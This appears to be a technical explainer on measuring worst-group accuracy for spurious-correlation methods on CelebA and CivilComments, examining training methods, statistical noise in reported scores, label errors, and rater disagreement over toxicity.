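The first update shifts weight towards groups with high losses, and the second improves the model on the weighted groups. The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change, respectively. Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.1, all four CelebA groups start with a weight of 25%, and the loss is 1.5 for blond men, 0.4 for blond women and 0.1 for the other two groups. One update raises the weight of blond men to 27.5%, and 20 updates at the same losses would raise it to 81%. In standard training, blond men have less than 1% of the weight throughout.

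With the usual settings, this made no difference on CelebA. It helped only when Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters or stopped training early:

| Group DRO on CelebA | Training, worst group | Test, worst group | Test, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |

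If the network fits every training photograph, as the baseline does, every group's loss is near zero and group DRO's weights have almost no effect. Regularization forces the model to make some training errors, and group DRO spreads them across the groups instead of concentrating them on blond men.

Accuracy also tends to drop more between training and test for small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. This term is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 86.7% to 87.8%, or about two more photographs of blond men classified correctly.

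After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 88.9%, and a model with fixed weights inversely proportional to group size reached 83.3%. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO. For neural networks, there may be no such weights.

On CivilComments, *Just Train Twice* reports 69.9% worst-group accuracy for group DRO, trained on four groups defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. Koh and colleagues had already reached 69.2% with a model whose training was balanced only by toxicity.

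### Reweighting and subsampling

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether such algorithms are needed. They compared group DRO with two simple ways to balance the training data. Reweighting samples examples from small groups or classes more often, and subsampling discards examples until all groups or classes are the same size. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over five runs.

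| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 61.3 ± 2.0% |
| Upweighting a first model's errors | No | 75.6 ± 7.7% | 67.8 ± 1.6% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 82.9 ± 2.2% | 67.5 ± 0.6% |
| Subsampling by class | No | 79.9 ± 3.3% | 51.2 ± 3.0% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 72.0 ± 1.9% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 71.8 ± 1.4% |
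| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 69.9 ± 1.2% |

Subsampling by group keeps 1,387 photographs from each CelebA group, or 5,548 in total. A model trained on this 3.4% of the training set scored only 1.3 points below group DRO. On both datasets, Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the three methods that use group labels. They conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the rest of the data.

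Subsampling also depends less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly regularized models, reweighting by group lost 12 points on average over four datasets, group DRO lost 10.3, and subsampling by group lost 1.5. Subsampling can work even when the model fits every training example, because it removes the correlation from the training data. In CelebA, for example, half of the men who remain after subsampling are blond.

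### Upweighting a first model's errors

*Just Train Twice* proposes a method for training data without group labels. A developer trains a standard model for a few epochs, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model on data in which each of those examples appears several times. The method assumes that a model that relies on a spurious correlation will make most of its mistakes where the correlation fails. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA and 69.3% on CivilComments, compared with 47.2% and 57.4% for standard training.

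On CelebA, the first model misclassified 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of its errors, which implies about 14,000 errors in total. Based on the published ratios, roughly three quarters of the misclassified photographs show blond women. The method therefore gives more weight to blond people in general, much as class balancing does. This may be why reweighting by class did at least as well on CelebA in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

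An experiment on Waterbirds supports this reading. Replacing each misclassified example with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular examples.

### Retraining the last layer

A classifier's last layer turns the features computed by the rest of the network into a decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that standard training learns the right features but gives spurious features too much weight in this layer. Their model trained in the standard way on Waterbirds was 73.8% accurate on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model reached 93.7%, so it had learned to recognise the birds.

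"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" proposes keeping the trained network but replacing its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. For CelebA, this dataset has 182 validation photographs from each group, 728 in all. The method fits the layer on ten such random subsets, using a penalty that sets many feature weights to zero, and averages the results. In CivilComments, where groups overlap, each comment counts only in the smallest group that contains it. Worst-group accuracy was 88.3% on CelebA and 70.1% on CivilComments.

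Fitting the last layer works better on examples the network has not seen before. *ProME* compares balanced training data with balanced validation data on one fixed CelebA network. The last layer fitted to training data scored 87.6%, while the one fitted to validation data scored 89.4%, even though 1,387 blond men were available in the training data and only 182 in the validation data. On Waterbirds, whose smallest training group has 56 images, the scores were 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data.

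Other researchers dispute that retraining the last layer is sufficient. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve worst-group performance but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues balanced the last layer and the rest of the network separately. On datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while balancing the rest lowered it by 0.3. On datasets where the problem was mainly rare attributes, balancing the last layer produced no gain and balancing the rest gained 1.1 points. Standard features therefore seem good enough for handling the spurious correlations in CelebA, but not for closing every kind of gap.

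### Scores from 2026

Two methods from 2026 have reported results of about 89% on the four CelebA groups. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reaches 89.2% and uses validation group labels only to choose settings. It builds a hard set from the validation photographs in each class on which the model does worst, then adjusts the features of some training photographs so that a last layer trained on them does better on the hard set. The method therefore fits the model to validation photographs, but not to their group labels. The hard set has 256 blond people, so it could include all 182 blond men in the validation set.

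*ProME* reaches 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on the 16 CivilComments groups. After a few epochs, it measures how much closer each training example's features are to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It splits the training set at the median of this measure and penalizes differences in loss between the two halves. It saves several versions of the network during training, then uses validation group labels to retrain the last layer of each and to choose the version with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

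The CivilComments score is 6.5 points above the next best in *ProME*'s table and 8.6 above Kirichenko and colleagues' result, far more than sampling error would explain. In a shorter CivilComments experiment, four variants of the first stage, including one without the penalty, differed by 10 points before the last layer was retrained and by only 0.3 afterwards, so the penalty seems to contribute little to the final score. Better base training, the choice among saved versions, or differences from the older protocol may explain more of the gain. On CelebA, choosing among several saved versions raised the score from 86.9% to between 89.3% and 89.9%.

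*ProME* also lists XRM, which infers the groups itself and then applies group DRO. XRM uses no group labels, and its reported scores are 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments.

### How much average accuracy the methods cost

Kirichenko and colleagues collected worst-group and average accuracies for several methods, including two not yet discussed. Correct-n-Contrast finds likely minority examples from a first model's errors and uses them to train better features. Spread Spurious Attribute uses the labelled validation set to guess group labels for the training set.

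| Method | CelebA, worst | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 46.9% | 95.3% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 92.9% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Upweighting a first model's errors | 81.1% | 88.0% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 88.8% | 89.9% | 68.9% | 81.7% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.8% | 92.8% | 69.9% | 88.2% |
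| Retraining the last layer | 88.3% | 91.3% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Every method lowers average accuracy, by 2.4 to 7.3 points on CelebA and by 1.0 to 10.4 points on CivilComments. Even a small drop adds many errors when the test set is large. Figures in *Just Train Twice* imply that its method correctly classifies at least 61 more of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set than standard training does, but makes about 1,500 more mistakes across the whole test set.

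Methods with almost the same worst-group accuracy can differ widely in average accuracy. On CivilComments, upweighting errors and Correct-n-Contrast differ by 0.4 points in worst-group accuracy and by 9.4 points in average accuracy. The difference in average accuracy would amount to about 12,600 comments on the full test set.

Across the models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower precision in the class where precision was worst. A moderation team that adopts such a model may catch more abuse in the group the model classifies least accurately, but may also have to review many more harmless comments.

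### Choosing settings with group labels

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings. *Just Train Twice* reports that choosing settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy lowered its method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.1% to 40.6%. The same change lowered the accuracy of Learning from Failure, a similar method, from 77.2% to 24.4%.

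Idrissi and colleagues found the same for all seven of their methods, which each lost between 10 and 24 points on average across four datasets. The method that upweights errors fell to 54.4%, below the 57.9% for standard training under the same rule.

Standard training also benefits from these labels. When group labels were used to choose among 50 combinations of settings, it reached 79.7% on CelebA, about 32 points more than in most papers that use it as a baseline.

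*Just Train Twice* still reached 82.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with labels for only a twentieth of the validation set, or 993 photographs. A random sample of that size contains about nine blond men, so each one changes the group's validation accuracy by 11 points, and the good result may be partly due to luck.

Developers without any group labels can choose settings by accuracy on the worse-performing of the two classes. Yang and colleagues found that, averaged over methods and datasets, this lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points compared with having validation group labels.

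### Changed training and test sets

Yazdan Parast and colleagues describe a CelebA training set that differs from the standard one:

| Group | Standard training set | Their training set |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 12,426 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 11,841 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| All | 162,770 | 48,534 |

Removing 70% of the CelebA photographs makes the blond and non-blond classes equal in size and raises the share of blond people among men from 2.0% to 10.5%. Both changes should make the task easier for a standard model. But the paper's results table compares the new method with figures for group DRO, upweighting errors and last-layer retraining that match those in the original papers, which used all 162,770 photographs.

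The paper's own standard model scored 30.6% in the worst group and 95.8% on average. These scores look more like those of a model trained on the full training set than one trained on the smaller, class-balanced set, so it is unclear which results depend on the smaller set. The paper uses the standard test set.

The same paper also uses a version of the dataset called CelebA*, with 10,200 training photographs and 100 test photographs from each group. On CelebA*, the new method raised worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0% and average accuracy from 74.5% to 89.8%. On the standard test set, average accuracy fell by 5 points. The average rises on CelebA* because blond men make up a quarter of its test set, compared with less than 1% of the standard one, so the method appears to avoid a trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy because of the choice of test set.

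### Differences smaller than the noise

The best published CelebA scores mentioned so far range from 88.3% to 89.8%. If blond men are still the worst group, that 1.5-point gap amounts to fewer than three photographs. At 89%, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 4.6 points either way. All the methods are tested on the same 180 photographs of blond men, so some of this error cancels out when two methods are compared, but an evaluator would need both methods' predictions for each photograph to know how much.

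Variation between runs adds to the uncertainty. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO outperformed subsampling on CelebA by 1.3 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points.

Tables that copy results from other papers can also mislabel the error. Sagawa and colleagues report 88.9% with an error of 2.3 points, which they calculated from the number of test photographs. Yazdan Parast and colleagues reprint this as 88.9 ± 2.3, but their caption describes the errors as standard deviations over three training runs.

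### A comparison under equal conditions

Yang and colleagues gave all their methods the same budget of 16 random settings and no group labels at any stage. Methods designed for groups had to treat the two classes as groups. These are some of the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Method | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO, on classes | 68.3% | 61.5% |
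| Upweighting a first model's errors | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| Resampling by class | 74.1% | 61.0% |
| Class weights, inverse square root of size | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| Last layer retrained on held-out data | 73.7% | 64.4% |
| Last layer retrained on class-balanced training data | 69.6% | 67.8% |

No method is best on both datasets. Upweighting errors beat standard training by 34 points on CelebA in the paper that introduced it, but here it does worse than standard training on both datasets. Resampling by class and retraining the last layer perform about equally on CelebA, given standard deviations of 2.2 and 0.8 points. Over all 12 datasets in the study, the two last-layer methods in the table have the highest averages, about 66% compared with 60% for standard training.

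Retraining the last layer scores 73.7% on CelebA here without validation group labels and 88.3% with them, which suggests that the labels add roughly 15 points. XRM's reported 89.1% without group labels suggests that they add less. Measuring how much group labels help would require testing both methods under the same conditions. The CivilComments scores are comparable only within the table, because the study uses its own selection of comments.

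### Reading a results table

- Which groups does the score cover, and how many test examples does the worst one have?
- Which group labels did each method use to train, to fit part of the model, and to choose settings?
- Did standard training get as thorough a search for settings as the new method?
- Did the authors run the other methods themselves or copy the numbers?
- Do the datasets have their standard sizes, 162,770 training and 19,962 test photographs for CelebA, and 269,038 and 133,782 comments for CivilComments-WILDS?
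- What does the number after "±" measure, and is the difference between methods clearly larger than both the variation between runs and the sampling error?
- How much average accuracy and precision did the method lose, and on what mix of groups did the authors compute the average?

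## Checking the labels for errors and disagreement

Computing a worst-group score means treating the dataset's labels as correct. On CelebA, the best published methods differ by fewer than three in the number of photographs of blond men they classify correctly, so a few wrong labels could change their ranking. On CivilComments, people disagree about what is toxic, so a label can also be disputed without being wrong.

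### Three tests of CelebA's labels

Wu and colleagues first measured how consistently people judge the 40 attributes. Two annotators independently labelled the same 1,000 random photographs. They disagreed on 3 photographs for "Eyeglasses" (all showed glasses pushed up onto the head), 23 for "Male" and 101 for "Blond Hair". For "High Cheekbones" they disagreed on 512, which is no better than tossing a coin. Only 12 attributes, not including "Blond Hair", reached 95% agreement.

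Most people are clearly not blond, so 101 disagreements on blond hair is a lot compared with the number of people called blond. If each annotator called about 150 people blond, in line with CelebA's own labels, they agreed on only about 100 of them, and each disagreed with about one in three of the other's blond labels.

The second test used photographs that appear in CelebA twice, for example with different brightness. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 such pairs with a face-recognition network and checked them by hand. Both copies show the same face, so their labels should match. They compared the number of mismatches with the number that random labels would produce:

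$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{N_{\text{differ}}}{2p(1-p)\,N},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $p$ is the share of photographs that have the attribute. A value of 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random labels. "Male" differed in 12 pairs (0.005), "Blond Hair" in 112 (0.083) and "Pointy Nose" in 860 (0.425).

The third test was an audit of the labels themselves, limited to the 12 attributes that people can judge consistently. Two people checked at least 500 photographs with each original value and reconsidered the cases on which they differed until they agreed. These are some of the results:

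| CelebA's label | Photographs checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Male: yes | 500 | 4.2% |
| Male: no | 563 | 0.2% |
| No Beard: yes | 837 | 1.2% |
| No Beard: no | 500 | 39.2% |
| Goatee: yes | 500 | 57.4% |
| Bald: yes | 500 | 43.4% |
| Gray Hair: yes | 500 | 17.0% |
| Mouth Slightly Open: yes | 500 | 1.6% |
| Mouth Slightly Open: no | 513 | 20.9% |

Blond hair is missing because it did not reach 95% agreement in the first test. For most attributes, one of the two label values is wrong far more often than the other. Wu and colleagues suggest three causes: stubble that only some people count as a beard, accessories cropped out of the photograph, and vague definitions.

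Park and He point out that the "Male" attribute does not record gender identity or biological sex. When an audit marks one of these labels wrong, it therefore shows only that the auditors perceived the person differently from the original annotators.

### Why other audits give different rates

In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had three evaluators check 50 photographs with each value of each attribute. The evaluators agreed with all 50 "Male" labels, and with 47 of 50 labels each for "blond" and "not blond". Across all attributes, they agreed with 85% of the labels.

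Finding no errors among 50 "Male" labels is consistent with an error rate of 4.2%, since a sample that small would contain no errors about 12% of the time. The results for facial hair differ by more than chance can explain. Terhörst and colleagues rejected 6% of the "Goatee" labels, while Wu and colleagues rejected 57%. For photographs labelled as bearded (negative for "No Beard"), they rejected 18% and 39% of the labels, respectively. The two teams probably had different ideas of how much hair makes a beard, so these error rates reflect the auditors' definitions as well as CelebA's mistakes.

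Other audits count photographs with at least one wrong label. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) puts the share at one third or more and concludes that CelebA may be unsuitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification. With 40 labels per photograph, an independent error rate of 1% per label would produce a share of about one third. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues checked a handful of attributes, including beards, eyeglasses and neckties, in 100 random photographs and found errors in 15. Neither figure gives the error rate for blond hair or perceived gender.

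The "Male" label is easy to check because CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, compare the labels across a person's photographs and correct the inconsistent ones. This method misses errors when all of a person's photographs have the same wrong label. It can also flag correct labels where CelebA has grouped two people as one. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that CelebA groups Jennifer Lopez with Jennifer Driver, and that its gender and age labels are often incorrect.

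Researchers still use the hair-colour task even though they know about these problems. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists inconsistent and inaccurate labels among the task's difficulties.

### How many "blond men" are blond men?

A small error rate in a large subgroup can matter a great deal to a small group inside it. CelebA's training set has 68,261 photographs labelled "Male", of which 1,387 are also labelled blond. If 4.2% of the 68,261 show women, and those women are blond as often as other women in CelebA (24%), the number of women among the "blond men" is

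$$68{,}261 \times 0.042 \times 0.24 \approx 690 .$$

Half of the group would then be women. The 4.2% comes from only 21 errors in 500 photographs. Its 95% interval is 2.8% to 6.3%, which corresponds to about 460 to 1,050 women. The calculation assumes that the audited photographs resemble the training set, that all 21 errors were women rather than unclear cases, and that annotators mistook blond women for men as often as they did dark-haired women.

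Two other pieces of evidence suggest that 690 is too high. The first is the duplicate test. If 4.2% of "Male" labels were wrong, and the errors in the two copies were independent, "Male" should have differed in about 180 of the 5,068 pairs, but it differed in only 12. At the error rate this implies, only about 45 of the "blond men" would be women. The errors may not be independent, though, since annotators could easily make the same mistake on both copies of a photograph.

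Model behavior also gives evidence of how many "blond men" are mislabeled women. The first-stage model in *Just Train Twice* classified only 5.3% of the training set's "blond men" as blond, compared with roughly 54% of the blond women. If half of the "blond men" were women, and the model classified them as accurately as other blond women, it would have classified at least 27% of the group as blond. By the same reasoning, the 5.3% result implies that at most about 10% of the group, or 140 photographs, are women. This bound would be too low if annotators mainly misjudged women with short hair and no makeup, because the model might treat them as men too.

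The hair labels of the men labelled "blond" could also be wrong. *SpurLens* (2025) asked Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether each person in CelebA has blond hair. The model classified more than 96% of these men as blond, a share that should have been lower if many of them had plainly dark hair. But it also classified 18% to 25% of the people labelled "not blond" as blond, so it applies the term more broadly than the labels do. Allowing for that, the results are consistent with up to about 4% of the men having hair as dark as that of other non-blond people. The results are less useful for checking light brown hair, which probably accounts for most disagreements.

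*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examined 3,839 CelebA photographs that were borderline for a standard hair-colour model. The predictions of a second model, which compares images with text, differed from the labels for 1,679 of them (44%). A few randomly chosen examples include four clear mislabels and two people whose hair colour is debatable. The 44% rate applies only to borderline photographs, and the second model also makes mistakes.

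None of these audits drew its sample from the blond men. The test set has 180 of them and the validation set 182, so three people could judge the hair colour and perceived gender of every one in a day.

### What each kind of error does to the score

The two kinds of error push the measured accuracy in opposite directions. Let $w$ be the share of "blond men" who are blond women, and $d$ the share who are dark-haired men. If the classifier says "blond" for a share $a$ of real blond men, $b$ of blond women and $c$ of dark-haired men, its measured accuracy on the group is

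$$(1-w-d)\,a + w\,b + d\,c .$$

A standard model recognises blond women far more often than blond men, so $b$ is greater than $a$ and the women raise the score. It hardly ever calls a dark-haired man blond, so $c$ is close to zero and those men lower it. The network that Hooker and colleagues trained had a $b$ of about 81% and a $c$ of about 1%. With those values and a true accuracy of 30% on blond men, the results are:

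| Errors in the group | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| 10% are blond women | 35.1% |
| 10% are dark-haired men | 27.1% |
| 10% of each | 32.2% |

These labeling problems don't change the finding that standard models fail on blond men. If some of the images in that group actually show women, the true error rate on blond men is higher than the published one.

Label errors matter more near the top of the ranking. If 10% of the "blond men" had dark hair, a classifier that judged every photograph correctly would score 90%, about the same as the best published methods. The answers from Qwen2-VL suggest that such a classifier would score nearer 96%, but we would have to check the photographs to know how much of the best methods' 10-point shortfall comes from their own mistakes. Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, the image model NASNet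 scores higher than the smaller ResNet-18 on the original labels but lower on the corrected ones.

Wrong group labels also affect training. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) show in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that these errors weaken methods that retrain a classifier's last layer on data balanced by group. On CelebA, such a method can use at most 182 photographs of blond men from the validation set.

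### Who rates a comment

The CivilComments labels have a different weakness because they depend on who rated the comments. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of American raters judge the same 25,500 comments from the dataset. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and a control pool as neither. A third of the comments were chosen for mentioning African Americans, a third for mentioning LGBTQ people and a third for mentioning neither. Five raters from each pool rated each comment.

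The average differences were small. The table gives the control pool's odds of choosing a more severe rating, relative to each of the other pools:

| Question | Relative to LGBTQ raters | Relative to African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Insult | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Profanity | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Threat | 0.82 | 0.71 |

If control raters called 30% of comments toxic, these odds would put LGBTQ raters at about 31%.

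The rater groups disagreed in both directions, so the average difference between them can be small even when they differ greatly on single comments. Four of five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters found a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour toxic, but no control rater did. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences.

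On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from another pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' averages were equal. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for having members of a community rate comments about that community.

The evidence is weaker than it seems, because two panels of five drawn from the same pool would also differ. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, two such panels differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.7, they do so about 2% of the time. Raters of every background may also disagree more about comments on identity. All 382,500 ratings are public, so an evaluator can check whether chance explains the differences by randomly shuffling raters between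 pools and counting how often the averages still differ by a point.

The choice of raters also affected the models trained on their labels, and which model looked best depended on who labelled the test set. Goyal and colleagues trained one BERT model on each pool's ratings. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' judgements had the lowest AUC on the CivilComments test labels (0.869, against 0.903 for the control pool's model and 0.914 for the African American pool's). It had the highest on HateCheck, a separate set of test cases for hate speech (0.792, against 0.746 and 0.709).

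Kumar, Kelley and colleagues found much larger differences between people in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They asked 17,280 Americans to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people per comment. When Jigsaw's Perspective gave a comment a 90% chance of being toxic, only half of the participants agreed. At least one participant disagreed in some way on 85% of comments, but this figure is inflated because Kumar and colleagues oversampled the kinds of comments that had divided people in a pilot study.

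In Kumar and colleagues' study, identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds of calling a comment toxic by 1.64 with other factors held constant, enough to raise a 30% rate to 41%. Participants applied their own idea of toxicity. Goyal and colleagues' study used different comments, and its raters had to answer at least 75% of a set of screening questions correctly and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. Such screening removes careless raters, but it probably also removes some honest disagreement.

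### Identity mentions that raters missed

Errors in the identity labels put comments in the wrong subgroup. In *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022) used a database of more than 14,000 gender and sexuality concepts to search 18,948 CivilComments texts that raters had not marked as mentioning gender or sexuality. They found 575 (3%) that seemed to mention one or the other. In one, a commenter called gender dysphoria a mental disorder, and none of the ten raters connected this with LGBTQ people.

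The 3% is a rough figure. The search also matched innocent words, such as "serve" in a remark about a group in Congress being unfit to serve, and the sample contained equal numbers of texts about religion, race, disability and no identity, unlike the full dataset. Even a much lower rate would matter for a small subgroup. The WILDS test set has 4,426 comments labelled as mentioning LGBTQ people and about 129,000 others. If 1% of the others contain a missed mention, the subgroup lacks about 1,300 comments, probably those with slang or indirect references. A model's accuracy on the comments that raters marked is weak evidence of its accuracy on the ones they missed.

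Some identity mentions that raters marked are lost when the fractions of raters are converted to yes-or-no labels. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite a comment containing the phrase "the gay", which four of ten raters marked as mentioning homosexuality. That is below the threshold of one half, so the yes-or-no label omits the mention.

### What a yes-or-no toxicity label leaves out

A comment that half of its raters found toxic gets the same label as one that all of them found toxic, and missing either one counts as the same error. An evaluator who keeps the fraction of raters who found each comment toxic can instead measure how often the model's decision matches that of a randomly chosen rater. If that fraction is $p$, the probability of a match is $p$ when the model flags the comment and $1-p$ when it doesn't.

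Suppose a group has four toxic comments, and two models each flag two of them:

| Raters who found it toxic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | flags | misses |
| 90% | flags | misses |
| 60% | misses | flags |
| 50% | misses | flags |
| **Accuracy** | 50% | 50% |
| **Agreement with a random rater** | 70% | 30% |

No model could score above 75% on the second measure here, because the raters disagree with each other. Model A is close to that limit, and its low accuracy comes entirely from comments the raters disagree on. Model B misses abuse that nearly everyone recognises, but worst-group accuracy does not show this difference between the models.

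### A relabelling procedure

An evaluator who suspects that labels explain part of a gap can check as follows:

1. Fix the model and its threshold, and read through its errors in the worst group to see what kinds of label problem occur.
2. Write a definition that settles those cases, such as whether dark blond counts as blond. Allow the answer "cannot tell". When Wu and colleagues relabelled "Mouth Slightly Open", they needed it for 797 photographs in which something hid the mouth.
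3. Draw random samples of the model's errors in the group, of its correct answers there, and of examples from neighbouring groups that might belong in it.
4. Have several people label the samples without seeing the original label or the model's answer. They should judge the attribute as well as the label.
5. Recompute the score from the new labels, with a range for the size of the samples and another for disputed cases.

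Five raters per comment is a reasonable minimum for labeling toxicity. In a pilot study by Kumar and colleagues, the average of five ratings was within 10% of the average of ten for 78% of comments, compared with 37% for two ratings. When people are evenly divided over a comment, five ratings still give an imprecise estimate of the share who find it toxic, with a standard error of 22 percentage points.

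The samples in step 3 matter because checking only the errors overstates the model's accuracy. The standard model from *Just Train Twice* caught 723 of the 1,260 toxic comments that mention Christians and missed 537. If new raters found that 20% of the missed comments were not toxic, removing those comments would raise accuracy from 57.4% to 62.7%. But if the raters also found that 10% of the caught comments were not toxic, removing both sets would give an accuracy of 60.2%.

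Toxic comments mislabelled as non-toxic can change the result more than both corrections. The test set has 12,101 comments that mention Christians and are labelled non-toxic. If raters find 10 toxic comments in a random sample of 500, about 240 of the 12,101 are toxic. If the model flagged a fifth of those, its accuracy on toxic comments drops to about 53%. With a sample of 500, the true number of mislabelled comments could be anywhere from about 130 to 440, which by itself puts the accuracy between 49% and 56%. Any small group has this problem when its missing members are labelled as part of a much larger group. On CelebA, an error rate of 1% among the 7,535 men labelled non-blond in the test set would mean that about 75 blond men are missing from the blond group, which has only 180.

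Software can find label errors faster than random sampling. Thyagarajan and colleagues train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and rank the examples by how little probability it gives to their labels. Of the 100 CelebA photographs with the least probable labels, 67 had errors, compared with 15 of 100 random ones. This ranking cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because it selects for errors. It can also flag correct labels in the group under study. A model that treats "man" as evidence against "blond" gives a low probability to the label of every correctly labelled blond man, so the ranking would flag the whole group. An evaluator who then deleted the flagged examples would remove the cases that the benchmark is meant to test.

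Correcting the test labels can also lower a score. Wu and colleagues corrected "Mouth Slightly Open" across CelebA, partly by hand and partly with classifiers trained on the hand-corrected part, which raised the share of open mouths from 48% to 63%. Four networks trained and tested on the original labels were about 94% accurate. Similar networks trained on the original labels but tested on the corrected ones reached only 85% to 86%, and they reached 95% when trained on corrected labels as well. Wu and colleagues call it counterproductive to clean only the test data. That is true if the goal is a better model, but the lower score is the more accurate measure of an existing model, provided that the new definition of the label is the one that matters.

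### One label or several

The strongest reason to keep disagreement in the labels is that a majority vote can override the people a comment is about. About 13% of Americans are African American. If every African American rater and 30% of other raters found a comment toxic, only 39% of a representative pool would call it toxic, and the majority label would be non-toxic. A model that left the comment up would be scored as correct. Goyal and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify "according *to whom*" a model performs best. Kumar and colleagues go further and propose setting a threshold for each user. In their data, this improved accuracy by 86% on average over Perspective's single threshold, while one threshold per demographic group improved it by 22%. The gap suggests that people in the same demographic group differ a great deal in what they consider toxic.

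There are also arguments against replacing the general majority's label with a community's majority label. Five LGBTQ raters do not represent all LGBTQ people, and more than one community has a claim to judge a comment about gay Muslims. Goyal and colleagues do not settle what to do when rater pools disagree. A single label is also practical, because a site has to either publish a comment or remove it, and results can be compared between papers only if they use the same labels. Some of the recorded disagreement also comes from careless rating, which a model should not learn.

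For toxicity, an evaluator can use both the majority label and the public individual ratings. The majority label gives the worst-group accuracy that other papers report, and the individual ratings show how much of the gap remains on comments where nearly all raters agreed. Hair colour needs less care because no community has a special claim to judge it. It is enough to leave out the photographs on which several people cannot agree and report how many of the 180 remain.

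## Judging what the subgroup labels can say about a deployed classifier

Even correct labels in these datasets may not describe the people a deployed classifier affects. The identity labels in CivilComments describe the people a comment mentions, who are often not the people whose comments a site removes. CelebA's labels describe how celebrities looked to annotators.

### Who is mentioned and who is writing

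A high false positive rate on comments that mention Black people means that a classifier often flags harmless comments that mention them. CivilComments can't show whether the classifier flags harmless comments by Black writers more often than those by other writers, because the dataset has no information about its writers.

The two problems are related, since people probably write about their own group more often than others do. Suppose a classifier flags 25% of harmless comments that mention Black people and 5% of all other harmless comments. If 20% of Black writers' harmless comments mention Black people, compared with 4% of other writers', the classifier flags 9% of Black writers' harmless comments and 5.8% of other writers'. CivilComments can supply the 25% and 5% flagging rates, but not how often each group of writers mentions Black people.

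A classifier can also react to how people write. Suppose the same classifier flags 10% of Black writers' other harmless comments because of their dialect, and a developer then lowers the rate for harmless comments that mention Black people from 25% to 5%. The benchmark gap may disappear, but the classifier still flags 9% of Black writers' harmless comments, compared with 5% of everyone else's.

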